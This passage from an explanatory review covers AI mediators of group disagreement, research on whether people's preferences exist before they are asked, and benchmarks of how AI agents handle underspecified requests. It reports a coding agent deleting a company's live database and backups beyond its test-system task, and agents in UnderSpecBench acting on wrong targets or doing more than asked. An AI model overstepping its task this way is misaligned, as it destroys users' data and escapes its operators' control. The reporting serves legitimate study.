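Here "wiser" means that someone who has learned to choose by a new value no longer needs the old one, because the new value clarifies what was important about the old one or balances it with something else. In the homework case, participants thought that someone who moved from instilling discipline to igniting curiosity had become wiser, since both values serve a sense of achievement and curiosity serves it better. They did not rank curiosity and a healthy family life in this way.

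The finished graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. About 89% of participants felt well represented, and 89% thought their own value was placed fairly after seeing one that others considered wiser. Three quarters gained respect for the other participants. On the abortion question, the value most common among women who had faced the decision rose to the top as more people took part, but slipped slightly in a simple count of votes. This suggests the method can give weight to relevant experience without anyone naming the experts beforehand, though the evidence is only one value on one question.

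The main weakness is step 4. GPT-4 wrote each story to make the change look like a gain in wisdom, so people may have agreed because the story was persuasive. A good test would be to show other people a story in which the same person makes the opposite change. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the model's biases could affect the graph.

Majority judgments can also form a circle again, with most people finding one value wiser than a second, the second wiser than a third, and the third wiser than the first. The graph contained one small circle, and the researchers ignored its arrows. They expect more circles where one side can win only if the other loses, and suggest voting or separate chatbots for different groups. Like groups with separate chatbots, the three friends could split up after lunch and meet again for dinner.

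### AI mediators in a dispute

It is easier to calmly discuss opinions about the voting age than money somebody owes you. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026), 164 people played an online seller in a quarrel over a basketball shirt. GPT-4o played the buyer, who wanted a refund, and each side had posted a bad review of the other. They had either a mediator based on GPT-5, a human mediator recruited online, or no mediator.

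Both sides in such a dispute can end up better off if they care about different things. The buyer put 57 of 100 points on a refund and 14 on keeping his review up. The average seller put 39 on refusing the refund and 30 on getting the review removed. Together they gain 87 points on these issues if the buyer gets the refund and takes down the review, but only 53 if the seller keeps the money and the review stays.

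| Mediator | Disputes | Ended without a deal | Opportunities used to suggest a trade-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 55 | 47% | 38% |
| Human | 50 | 58% | 7% |
| None | 59 | 54% | – |

The AI mediator suggested far more trade-offs than the human mediators, who tended to say only that both sides would have to compromise. Its suggestions were often specific, such as a partial refund in return for changing both reviews. When the two sides' priorities differed most, the AI seemed to help them gain more in total than the human mediators did, but the evidence was borderline. According to ratings by another language model, sellers' messages became less angry, fearful or sad after the AI stepped in, but did not improve significantly after a human stepped in.

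The differences in how many disputes ended without a deal could easily be due to chance. The human mediators were beginners. The buyer was always a machine, so the study can't show how two angry people would respond.

### Sending an AI representative

Mediation takes time, because everyone has to write, read and vote. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where AI agents do this for people. An agent interviews its user and keeps notes. It can then join discussions without telling the user, write an opinion on the user's behalf, propose statements and rank other agents' statements. The site combines the rankings with the Schulze method to pick a winning statement. Users can correct what their agents wrote.

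At the time of the study, the site had 159 agents and 2,404 opinions. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes alone were more alike than those written after an interview on the topic, with an average similarity of 0.745 against 0.649 (1 means identical). In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. Longer notes did not make the opinions more distinctive. The comparison included only 33 opinions that followed an interview, but it suggests that the agents partly expressed what language models tend to write on a topic rather than what their users thought.

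Users rarely noticed or corrected such mistakes. Only 8 of the 91 people whose agents ran on the site ever revised an opinion. Correcting an agent's notes also affects only future discussions, so the agent's earlier contributions keep the error.

Low and colleagues then compared ten ways of producing a group statement in ten discussions, with two language models as judges. The website's own method produced the statements that best matched users' views, but they scored only about 2 out of 5 for how easy they were to act on. Nora, Tom and Iris, for example, can all agree that everyone should enjoy the afternoon and still not know where to be at two o'clock. Asking one language model to write something specific raised the score to between 3 and 4, but one of the judges rated the result much lower for how well it represented users.

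### When the disagreement will not go away

Some conflicts have no compromise that both sides would accept. *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?* (Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues, 2026) discusses issues such as abortion and war, where people start from incompatible values and feel that criticism of their view is an attack on who they are. The paper argues against AI tools that count a shift to more moderate views as a success. Someone who moves from 7 to 4 on a scale of opinions about immigration may have reconsidered, or may just be tired of arguing.

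Their prototype, CONSIDER, tries to help people understand a disagreement without ending it. They follow John Stuart Mill, who argued that an opposing view may be right, may contain part of the truth, or may at least help people understand their own view better. A session has five stages:

1. The user picks a topic and a specific question within it.
2. A chatbot asks what they believe, why, and how strongly, and they confirm or correct its summary.
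3. A separate AI agent writes a profile of somebody who disagrees, including commitments that this person would not give up.
4. Another agent discusses the question with the user from that point of view.
5. Other language models analyse the conversation and show where the two sides agreed, where they differed and which values were at stake.

Writing the opposing profile in advance should make the chatbot less likely to give way or echo the user. Sixteen experts tried the prototype and warned that people might treat the discussion as a contest, become more fixed in their views, or come to prefer arguing with a machine to arguing with people. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues have not yet tested whether CONSIDER helps people understand a disagreement better.

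There is some evidence that AI assistants can also improve conversations between people who disagree. *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised trial of an AI assistant that suggested messages during divisive political conversations online. When one person had the assistant, their partner rated the conversation more highly, and both became more willing to let opponents express their views in public. Their positions on policy stayed the same. Conversations like these may make it easier for people to accept a decision they oppose, but they still need a way to decide, such as a vote.

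### Objections to AI mediation

One objection is that people can agree on a text without agreeing on what it means. In Klingefjord and colleagues' study, a Christian participant helped create a card called "Religious Adherence", which said that the chatbot should help users follow their religious beliefs. She then said she accepted this only for fellow Christians, because encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith would violate her own. The chatbot thanked her and ended the interview. Someone who saw only the card's title could mistake it for an agreement between religions.

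Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can describe several views, and that people may endorse it as a fair account of where they differ. This use is sensible, provided nobody presents the endorsement as agreement on what to do. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* reports a deeper criticism by Volpe (2025), who argues that Habermas did not think deliberation should aim at consensus. A system trained to maximise approval might therefore play down a disagreement that people needed to argue about.

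The mediator also influences what people can choose. If the Habermas Machine never writes a statement that suggests splitting up for the afternoon, nobody can vote for that option. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) also cites Palomo Hernández, who argues that the training data, the target and the voting rule all carry assumptions about what deliberation is for. Tessler and colleagues found no significant link between the side that a group's statements leaned towards and the direction in which its members' views moved, but their test couldn't detect options that were missing from the statements.

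Human mediators frame choices too, and the machine at least has a voting rule that organisers can inspect. Tessler and colleagues (2026) point out that organisers could change this rule to give minorities more weight. Letting participants add their own statements to the ballot, as Habermolt's agents can, would also limit the machine's influence.

*Computation and Deliberation*, an article on the Communications of the ACM blog, argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships on which democratic participation depends. People who write privately to a machine may miss the chance to build those relationships, and Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that their method could lose this benefit of meeting in person. The benefit matters for the three friends, who will still be travelling together tomorrow and may learn more from talking to each other, even awkwardly, than from reading a well-written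 compromise.

Another objection is that the participants may not represent the people a decision affects. Tessler and colleagues recommend careful selection, but a sample that mirrors a country may still leave out those with most at stake. Two hundred typical UK residents discussing prisons and asylum will include few prisoners or asylum seekers, if any. Better sampling also cannot settle who is entitled to take part. In *Bringing AI participation down to scale*, Moats and Ganguly (2025) reviewed the OpenAI programme that supported the moral graph and nine other projects. They found that the projects shared mostly unspoken assumptions, and called for other forms of participation, perhaps from outside the technology industry.

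### From opinions to decisions

Most of this evidence concerns opinions. The five statements on abortion policy, the UK groups' statements on the voting age and Habermolt's winning statements aren't binding, and CONSIDER doesn't try to produce a decision. The moral graph describes how a chatbot should behave, but Klingefjord and colleagues had not yet tested a chatbot trained on it. Only the dispute over the shirt ended in a deal or a refusal that affected the participants, through a bonus of up to three dollars.

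People may behave differently when more depends on the result. In the Habermas Machine experiments, participants had little reason to misstate their views. If the statement were going to set their taxes, some would probably write a more extreme opinion to pull the compromise towards them, as Tom did when he gave the museum a zero. They might also check more carefully what a vague sentence would allow.

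Tessler and colleagues' 2026 paper describes a dispute over how to allocate donated kidneys in the United States. In the early 2000s, patients and others objected that the existing rules might be unfair to older people and neglect medical urgency. Experts, patients and campaigners argued over the trade-offs through many rounds of consultation, and took 20 years to produce a formula that weighs ten factors. An AI mediator could have summarised the comments and drafted compromises much faster, but someone with authority would still have had to adopt the formula, and some patients would still have had to wait longer for a kidney because of it.

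## Whether people have goals before they are asked

The Habermas Machine can draft a group statement only after everyone has written down an opinion. An assistant that asks a traveller what she wants, or infers it from her choices, likewise relies on her already having a preference. Researchers who would rather show her options think she may still be forming one. If she already prefers museums, a badly worded question only makes that preference harder to see, and enough good questions will reveal it. If she has no preference yet, the question may create one, and more questions of the same kind would then make the assistant more confident in a preference that its own wording produced.

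In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), Slovic thinks that when choices are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as those about jobs, homes and surgery, people usually have a *constructed preference*. They put it together when someone asks, so the form of the question affects it. He illustrates this with a borrowed joke about three baseball umpires. The first calls the pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them." Slovic thinks the third is usually right about such choices. A traveller with an unstated goal is like the second umpire, because she already knows what she wants and can report it.

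### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

The classic evidence comes from a study of gambling choices. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, asked 173 students to choose between pairs of imaginary bets. In one pair, the safer bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The long shot had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Both bets pay about $3.95 on average. An hour later, the students saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each one.

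Someone with a settled preference should put the higher price on the bet she chose. But students who had chosen the safer bet priced the long shot higher 83% of the time, while those who had chosen the long shot priced the safer bet higher only 6% of the time. Carelessness would have produced many more contradictions of the second kind, so it can't be the main explanation. The students also felt as strongly about the choices they later contradicted as about their other choices.

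Lichtenstein and Slovic think people use different methods to price a bet and to choose between two bets. To set a price, people start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, but not far enough. A choice has no such starting point, and the chance of winning matters more.

Fourteen other students played for real money. They answered each question three times, and heard their earlier answers before the third. Six still reversed on every pair in which they chose the safer bet, and five did so sometimes. Lichtenstein and Slovic also published part of an interview with a student who chose a safe bet over a long shot three times in a row. He priced the safe bet at 400 points each time, and the long shot at 500, 650 and 550. If he stood by his last answers, he would buy the long shot for 550 points, swap it for the safe bet he preferred, and sell that for 400, which would leave him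 with no bet and 150 fewer points. The researchers interviewed 11 students about their reversals. Nine changed at least one answer, three of them only after hearing how they could lose points in this way, and two refused to change anything.

According to Slovic, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to eliminate the effect with experiments designed to rule out 13 possible flaws, including the chance that people behaved oddly because the experimenters were psychologists, but the reversals remained.

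Slovic also describes a choice between two road safety programmes, one of which saved more lives but at a higher cost per life saved. When people had to choose, 67% picked the one that saved more lives. Other people saw the same figures with one missing, and filled in a value that would make the programmes equally good. Their answers implied that only 4% of them would have picked the programme that saved more lives. Slovic and his colleagues suggest that people who have to choose look for a good reason, and find one in the most important feature.

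The road safety result means that an assistant can get different weights from the same traveller depending on whether it asks her to compare two plans or to state a trade-off. She may choose the plan with the famous museum but, when asked how much extra walking the museum is worth, give a figure that favours the other plan. Neither answer is clearly the true one. Asking again may not help, as the interview with the student shows. Most of his answers hardly varied as long as the form of the question stayed the same, so an assistant that asked only for choices would have concluded that his preference was settled.

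### Answers without opinions

People also answer questions on which they have no view. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) traces this finding to the political scientist Philip Converse. In 1964, Converse reported on Americans who had answered the same policy questions several times over four years. On a typical question, about 13 out of 20 people took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 out of 20 expected if everyone had tossed a coin. If some people had fixed opinions and the rest answered at random, this would mean that only about 30% had fixed opinions.

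The others don't seem to have changed their minds, because their second answers were generally no better than their first at predicting their third. Answers to one question, about what government and private business should each do in areas such as housing and electricity, fitted a mixture of fixed opinions and random answers almost perfectly. Researchers now call the random answers *non-attitudes*. Ghafouri and colleagues explain that people give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and that survey results change dramatically when "I don't know" is one of the options.

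Converse's respondents were much steadier about which party they supported than about issues. Those who had shown concern about an issue unprompted also gave steadier answers on it. An assistant could therefore give more weight to what a traveller brings up herself than to her answers to its questions. A bad knee she mentions before anyone asks about walking probably matters, while an answer like "modern, I suppose" to a question about what kind of art she likes may not.

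People have more experience with holidays than with electricity policy, so they may have fewer non-attitudes about holidays. Non-attitudes are most likely when the assistant asks about something the user has never had to consider, such as which of two unfamiliar districts she would rather walk through.

### Goals that people forget to mention

People can also have a goal and fail to think of it. In *Generating Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) studied business students looking for summer internships. The students had a week to think about what mattered to them, with a reminder halfway through, and then sent in their lists. A few days later they saw 29 possible objectives, such as good pay or the chance to learn new skills, and ticked those that were important to them.

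The 28 students who finished the study ticked about 15 objectives on average. Their own lists had included 6.8 of these and missed 7.9. They rated the missed objectives almost as important as the ones they had thought of, at 6.8 out of 9 compared with 7.4. In another of the studies, 70 people on an executive business course listed their reasons for choosing it. A week later they ranked what had mattered most, and 35% put first an objective they had not listed.

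It is hard to tell how many of these objectives people had forgotten and how many the list suggested to them. They didn't agree to everything, since they left about half of the list unticked. They also gave only 2.9 out of 9 to mentoring other employees, an objective the researchers slipped in at the rating stage. But nobody had ticked that one, so its low rating doesn't show that people held the others beforehand.

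Whether or not a traveller has goals before she is asked, an open question about what she wants is likely to miss a lot, even if she has thought about it for a week. In *Improving the generation of decision objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010) found that people listed more objectives when they were given category names, or when the researchers challenged them to do better and warned them that important ones were missing. An assistant could offer headings such as food, pace, cost and company, and say that most people leave out something they care about. This takes one message and doesn't propose any particular goal, though the headings still direct her attention.

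### The case for stable preferences

In *Will I Like A "Medium" Pillow?* (2008), Simonson accepts that the form of a question often affects the answer but thinks researchers have read too much into this. Simonson argues that much of their evidence shows only that people find it hard to judge a feature in isolation, and so rely on whatever comparison is available. Someone shopping online may have no idea whether she would like a medium pillow, and pick it because the other options are soft and firm. She may still have a definite preference that she discovers when she first sleeps on it. *The Synthesis of Preference*, a commentary on this argument, calls such preferences "dormant". It also summarises Simonson's complaint that experimenters often choose methods that make large effects likely but don't resemble ordinary decisions.

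If Simonson is right, an assistant should be wary of concluding that a traveller has no preference just because her answers change with the wording of the question. She may need to try the options more than she needs another question about them. For example, she could learn more about what she likes from twenty minutes in a small free museum than from ten comparisons of museum descriptions.

Defenders of construction replied in *Preference construction and preference stability* (2008) that a constructed preference can also be stable, and that it is unclear what makes a preference "inherent". They added that constructing a preference can affect how much people enjoy the thing they prefer. A traveller who reads a glowing description of a museum may enjoy her visit more because of it, so her enjoyment doesn't prove that she had the preference before she read the description.

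The two sides disagree less about what an assistant should do than about whether people have goals before they are asked. If a traveller reliably wants a long lunch, however the assistant asks, she should get one, whether she has always liked long lunches or came to like them later. An assistant needs to know when preferences are stable enough to act on.

Experience and feedback can make people's preferences more consistent. Slovic reports that researchers eliminated preference reversals in experimental markets where people made the same decisions repeatedly, saw the results and paid heavily for contradicting themselves. Few travellers face such conditions when they plan a single day abroad. They come closer with everyday choices such as what to have for breakfast or how far to walk, where they have had years of feedback. An assistant can therefore rely more on a traveller's plain answer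 about coffee than on her answer about opera if she has never been to one. Ghafouri and colleagues also accept that people probably have stable preferences when one option is clearly better than another. For example, a traveller doesn't need much self-knowledge to reject a plan that sends her to a closed museum.

Even difficult moral judgments can be fairly steady. In *On the Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), participants chose which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. They answered the same questions in ten sessions over two weeks, with only the order of presentation changing. On controversial cases they changed their answers around 10–18% of the time on average, far less than if they had answered at random but often enough to matter to a patient. Answers were less stable when people took longer or found the decision harder.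 An assistant could treat a long hesitation as a sign that the answer may change.

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise with more than 400 people over three to five sessions. People changed their answers to the same case 6–20% of the time. The researchers also fitted a simple model to each person's decisions, and for several participants the model changed significantly between sessions. The models also predicted people's answers less accurately over time. Some participants therefore seem to have changed how they weighed the patients' circumstances, whereas Converse's respondents mostly seem to have answered at random. An assistant should give more weight to a traveller's recent answers if her tastes are changing, but not if she is guessing.

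### Contradictions in the ratings that train chatbots

Chatbot developers depend on people's ratings, so they particularly want to know which ratings mean anything. Ghafouri and colleagues examined PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbots' replies. They found 44 cases in which the same person scored the same reply to the same message twice, at least 15 points apart, and sorted these cases into four kinds.

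| Kind of response | Example from PRISM | Cases | Recommended treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: no preference behind the score | A polite reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 | 25 | Leave out or give less weight |
| Constructed preference: depends on what comes to mind | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 | 14 | Ask in a better way and interpret with caution |
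| Measurement artefact: the rater misread or misunderstood | A reply that only repeated the question scored 47 and 1 | 4 | Fix the task or screen the raters |
| Genuine preference, not yet firm | A reply agreeing with a political statement scored 63 and 85 | 1 | Use for training |

Ghafouri and colleagues looked only at contradictory ratings, so their figures don't show how common each kind is among ratings in general. They also sorted the contradictions partly by their own view of the content. They assumed that nobody could have a real preference about a reply to "Hello", so contradictory scores for greetings counted as non-attitudes almost by definition.

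For wider use, they recommend four checks. On the day trip, an assistant could apply them like this:

- *Over time*: ask about museums in the morning and again in the afternoon.
- *Across wordings*: describe the same walk as "twenty minutes on foot" and as "1.5 kilometres".
- *Across orders*: put the river plan before the museum plan, then after it.
- *Across related questions*: see whether somebody who says she hates crowds also turns down the busy market.

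Ghafouri and colleagues applied the check on wording to PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful requests to a chatbot were, from 0 to 100. When two requests meant the same thing, 71% of paired ratings were within 15 points of each other, but 17% were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded request for much the same thing.

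Removing the most inconsistent raters flipped the majority's verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of requests. According to the paper's abstract, this filtering also shifts average ratings by over 13 points, but in the detailed results, 13.2 points is the gap between the more consistent and the less consistent half of the raters. If the halves were the same size, dropping the less consistent one would raise the average by only about 6.6 points.

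The flipped verdicts show that the result depends heavily on whose ratings count, but not that the remaining raters were right. Someone who gives every request 100 is perfectly consistent, so the filter may favour severe raters as well as thoughtful ones. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is an open question whether such filtering would produce a better reward model.

### When two people mean different things by "helpful"

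None of the four checks can show whether people understand a question in the same way. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of the word "helpful", which one rater may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and another practical enough to act on.

Suppose two raters are asked which of two replies is more helpful to someone who has just lost her job. One reply lists the benefits she can claim, and the other consoles her. Anna takes "helpful" to mean informative and always picks the list. Ben takes it to mean supportive and always picks the consolation. Both give the same answer a week later, when the replies are swapped, and when the question is slightly reworded, so both pass every consistency check. They disagree because they read the question differently, though it looks like a difference in values. If they had been asked which reply was more informative, both would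 have picked the list.

The checks compare each person's answers only with her own other answers, so they miss differences in how people understand a question when each person sticks to one interpretation. To find these differences, researchers can ask people how they understood the question, or test statistically whether groups with similar views on other items answer this one differently. A developer could give Anna and Ben different chatbots if they want different things, but should rewrite the question if they only read it differently.

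When a traveller asks for a restful day, she may always mean one without crowds, while the assistant takes her to mean one with few stops. Her consistency then makes the assistant more confident in its mistake. It could check by asking her to choose between a plan with two crowded stops and one with five quiet stops.

### A test for use in conversation

These findings suggest a way to tell an unstated goal from an unformed one during the conversation. The assistant asks the traveller a question to which "I haven't decided" is an acceptable answer. If she states a preference, the assistant later offers her the same choice in a different form. For example, if she says she prefers museums to the river, it might show her two complete plans that differ mainly in this respect, with the river plan first. Her preference should stay the same if she had it before she was asked, but it often won't if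 she made it up to answer the question.

Suppose the assistant thinks she is equally likely to have a settled preference or none. Her two answers will agree 95% of the time if she has one and half the time if she has none.

| What the assistant sees | Probability that her preference is settled |
|---|---|
| Before the second question | 50% |
| Her answers agree | 66% |
| A third answer, in another form, agrees too | 78% |
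| Her first two answers disagree | 9% |

With these made-up figures, one contradiction is much stronger evidence than one agreement. The assistant should therefore be quick to start showing options after a contradiction, but cautious about buying non-refundable tickets just because she has said the same thing twice. If she says she hasn't decided but keeps picking plans that include museums, her goal is probably tacit.

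When an assistant asks a user about her goal a second time, it has to put the question in a different form, because people remember what they said and like to appear consistent. It should also ask before showing her anything that might change her mind, since otherwise a new answer could reflect something she has learned. If her two answers differ, the assistant can ask what changed. If she says that it has stopped raining, she had a goal all along, and it was something other than visiting museums.

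The test takes an extra question, so it makes sense for choices that are expensive or hard to undo, but not for choosing between two bakeries. It is also extrapolated from surveys and gambling experiments, whose participants weren't trying to plan anything. In a real conversation, the traveller might give the same answer twice just to get on with her day.

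## How well current AI systems notice missing and changing goals

An assistant will ask whether a traveller's preference is settled only if it notices that something may be missing. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of AI agents that research a topic and write long answers, separates three responses to an incomplete request: asking, stating an assumption and carrying on, and carrying on as if nothing were missing. The last is the riskiest, because the traveller has no sign that the assistant guessed.

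Tests from 2025 and 2026 suggest that AI systems are good at guessing what most people want but bad at guessing what varies from person to person. Most systems rarely ask unless someone pushes them to, and they are bad at telling which of their guesses are wrong. The newest models tested were GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Stronger models have come out since, so current systems may do better.

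### Guessing what a request leaves out

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, measured how often models meet requirements that the prompt doesn't mention. They collected 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks: giving travel advice, explaining code and describing products. Each prompt stated only ten of them. In 41.1% of cases, GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3 met an unmentioned requirement at least 98% of the time. This share was higher for format requirements, such as opening with a summary (70.7%), than for requirements that apply only in some circumstances, such as warning about the weather (22.9%).

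One example is a request for a plan for a week in China in July. The traveller will probably get a well-organised itinerary, but it may not mention that she needs a visa. A requirement like vegan food is even harder to notice, since nothing in the request suggests it.

A model's guesses about unstated requirements can also change when the developer updates it. Between versions, models became more than 20% worse at meeting 5.9% of unstated requirements, nearly twice the rate for stated ones. One update to GPT-4o in 2024 made it 48% less likely to write text that readers can skim. A traveller whose assistant has always reminded her about visas can't count on the reminders continuing. Developers can't solve this just by stating every requirement, because the models' accuracy could fall by 19% as prompts grew longer. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may handle long lists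 of requirements better.

Skill sometimes cannot make up for missing information. In ClarEval (March 2026), the coding benchmark by Li and colleagues, GPT-4o solved 89% of programming problems with complete descriptions but only 9% of the deliberately incomplete versions. Vague terms such as "clean up" caused the most trouble. Engineers had checked that nobody could solve the incomplete versions without making assumptions, so the low score reflects the need to ask for missing details more than GPT-4o's programming ability.

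### Asking without being pushed

Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Ambig-SWE*, tested whether coding agents can tell a complete request from an incomplete one. They took 500 real reports of software problems and had GPT-4o write a short version of each that left out most of the detail. Each agent got either the full or the short version and could question a simulated user who had the full report. Ideally, it would ask questions when given a short version and start work immediately when given a full one.

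When the instructions didn't mention questions, the agents almost never asked any. The table shows the results when the instructions said the agent could ask, and when they said asking was critical to success.

| Model | May ask: needless questions | May ask: missed questions | Critical: needless questions | Critical: missed questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8% | 44% | 3% | 18% |
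| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0% | 81% | 36% | 10% |
| Deepseek-v2 | 30% | 31% | 4% | 94% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 46% | 57% | 93% | 6% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

Stronger instructions made Llama ask about nearly everything, whether or not it needed to. Only Claude Sonnet 4 became better at telling the two kinds of report apart without making more of either mistake. The researchers counted only questions in the first three turns, so they may have missed later ones.

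Every model solved significantly more of the short versions of the reports when it had to ask questions. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its success rate on the full reports, and Llama reached 54% of its own. The Claude Sonnet models read the code first and then asked roughly four questions, mostly on how the program should behave. Qwen asked six, some of which it could have answered from the code, and when it was told which file to change, it searched for the file again anyway. A good travel assistant would do as the Claude Sonnet models did, looking up the museum's opening hours itself and asking only about things it can't look up, such as whether the traveller has a bad knee.

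In ClarEval, GPT-5-Coder recovered 95% of the missing requirements after an average of 1.5 turns. Li and colleagues conclude from such scores that the field has largely solved ambiguity detection in standard tasks. But their agents were told to clarify, and every task was ambiguous, so an agent that always asks would do well. The scores show that some agents ask good questions when told to. Even then, Aider, a coding tool that also ran on GPT-5, recovered only 40% of the requirements.

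Other tests let the model decide whether to ask the user. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (May 2026) gave three models office tasks with missing details and a tool for asking questions. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. Some missing details are harmless, so the ideal rate may be below 100%. Late questions are also a concern, because a travel assistant might book the morning's activities before it asks. On average, the first question came 43% of the way through the work for GPT-5.2 and 50% for Claude.

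*CONTRA* (October 2026) reports that coding agents still often fail to ask necessary questions when the model alone decides whether to ask. Its method looks for a wide range of possible questions, then keeps those whose answers would change how the program behaves. With GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5-mini, this method balanced asking necessary questions against avoiding unnecessary ones better than three other methods.

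*Ask or Assume?* (March 2026) also assigns detecting missing information and writing code to separate parts of the system. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, this arrangement solved 69.4% of software tasks with missing information, compared with 61.2% for a single agent. It asked few questions on simple tasks and more on complex ones.

AI agents can notice that a brief leaves something out and still fail to ask about it. *From topology-optimization brief to solver-checked release* (November 2026) describes an engineering test in which agents turned written briefs into instructions for software that calculates the best shape for a part. When the agent was allowed to ask questions, it corrected all six remaining misreadings, but it also asked 45 questions about briefs that were already complete. The researchers then let it ask only about details it had marked as assumptions. This stopped the needless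 questions, but the agent got three fewer results right because it often marked an assumption and then didn't ask about it. Requiring it to resolve every important assumption before finishing might work better, though the researchers haven't tested this.

### Acting on the wrong thing

A missed question matters more when the assistant can do things that are hard to undo. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident at PocketOS, which makes software that car rental businesses depend on. A coding agent was reportedly working on a task in the company's test system. Its instructions didn't confine it to that system, and it deleted the real database and its backups.

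UnderSpecBench (July 2026) contains 69 routine maintenance jobs, such as deleting old files or restarting a service. Each comes in 32 wordings, which vary in how clearly they state the action, how precisely they identify its target and how much damage a mistake could do. The agents worked without asking for approval, and a program then checked what they had changed.

Depending on the system, agents changed the wrong thing or did more than the job required in 55.8–67.8% of the runs in which they acted. The paper's abstract gives this as a share of all runs, but the figure excludes the many runs in which the agent did nothing. The table uses all runs.

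| System | Did the right thing and no more | Changed the wrong thing or did too much | Asked the user instead of acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code | 21.4% | 27.0% | 44.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 in OpenCode | 19.8% | 27.9% | 38.3% |
| Codex-5.1-mini in Codex | 15.5% | 32.6% | 31.8% |
| Codex-5.1-mini in OpenCode | 25.3% | 32.2% | 10.5% |
| DeepSeek-v4 in OpenCode | 36.8% | 46.3% | 1.7% |

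DeepSeek-v4 nearly always acted, so it had both the most successes and the most violations. It would have ranked first in a test that counted only completed jobs.

Unclear targets caused the most trouble. When the instruction identified the target exactly, 67.9% of the agents' actions were right, compared with 8.6% when it used the vaguest descriptions, such as "the old one". The possible damage made almost no difference to whether the agents acted. They did so in 65.5% of runs for contained jobs and 64.0% for jobs on shared or live systems. If a traveller with three reservations said "cancel the old one", an assistant like this would probably pick one and cancel it, whether or not she could get a refund. An assistant using Horvitz's calculation would be more cautious when a mistake would do more harm.

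The software around a model also affects how often it asks questions. Codex-5.1-mini asked three times as often in Codex as in OpenCode, and Ji and colleagues suspect this is because Codex gives it an explicit tool for asking. Adding such a tool is much easier than retraining a model.

These rates don't predict how often accidents happen in practice, since many companies require a person to approve risky actions. But approval may protect people less than it seems to. Ji and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that Claude Code users approve 93% of its permission requests, which suggests some users may stop reading them. The study also used small versions of Claude and Codex, so larger models may be more careful.

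### Knowing when a guess may be wrong

An assistant needs to know how likely its guess is to be right before it can judge whether a question is worth asking. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this in September with a puzzle in which a person describes a piece and an AI system tries to pick it out of 24 similar ones. GPT-4.1 chose correctly 53% of the time. The probability it gave to its choice while answering averaged 97%, but when the researchers separately asked it how likely each piece was, its confidence averaged 55%, much closer to its actual accuracy.

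That average is less useful than it looks, because the assistant also has to identify which of its guesses are doubtful. In random pairs of one correct and one wrong choice, GPT-4.1 gave the correct one higher confidence only 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

The models became less sure when the instructions were vague. But when the researchers added pieces that looked like the right one, errors rose from 19% to 50% while the models' stated uncertainty barely changed. An assistant might therefore realise that "somewhere nice" is vague, but still confidently book the wrong café when two have similar names. The models seldom asked for clarification. GPT-5.5, the newest model, did so after 6.2% of instructions, compared with 16.7% for GPT-5 and 3.5% for GPT-4.1.

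Poelitz and colleagues then showed recorded moves to 210 people and asked what they would do next. Most groups couldn't see the puzzle board.

| What people had to go on | Accepted correct moves | Accepted wrong moves |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 79% | 78% |
| The message and a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| The same, with warnings on about half of the wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
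| The same, with warnings when the AI was unsure | 60% | 50% |
| The original message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% |

With the original messages, people couldn't tell correct moves from incorrect ones. Warnings attached to incorrect moves helped, but the researchers could place them only because they knew which moves were incorrect. Warnings based on GPT-4.1's own uncertainty made people reject more correct moves as well. That uncertainty identified mistakes no better than chance on the moves in this part of the study, so a better signal might make warnings useful.

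The description of the piece, which needed no such signal, reduced acceptance of wrong moves by 21 percentage points and hardly affected acceptance of correct ones. A travel assistant can do the same by giving the café's full name, address and menu instead of saying it has "booked the café".

### Goals behind the request

Sometimes a request seems complete but rests on something the person wrongly assumes the assistant knows. In *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, Sikes and Sreedharan (2026) give the example of a customer who asks a bank's chatbot to pay her rent. She expects it to schedule a credit card payment for the end of the month, but it pays immediately from her current account, which leaves her overdrawn.

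Experiments published in November tested AI models on planning puzzles about tasks such as stacking blocks and delivering packages. Each model saw only part of a person's goal, along with the plan the person expected, which was based on false beliefs about the starting situation. The model then had to name the complete goal.

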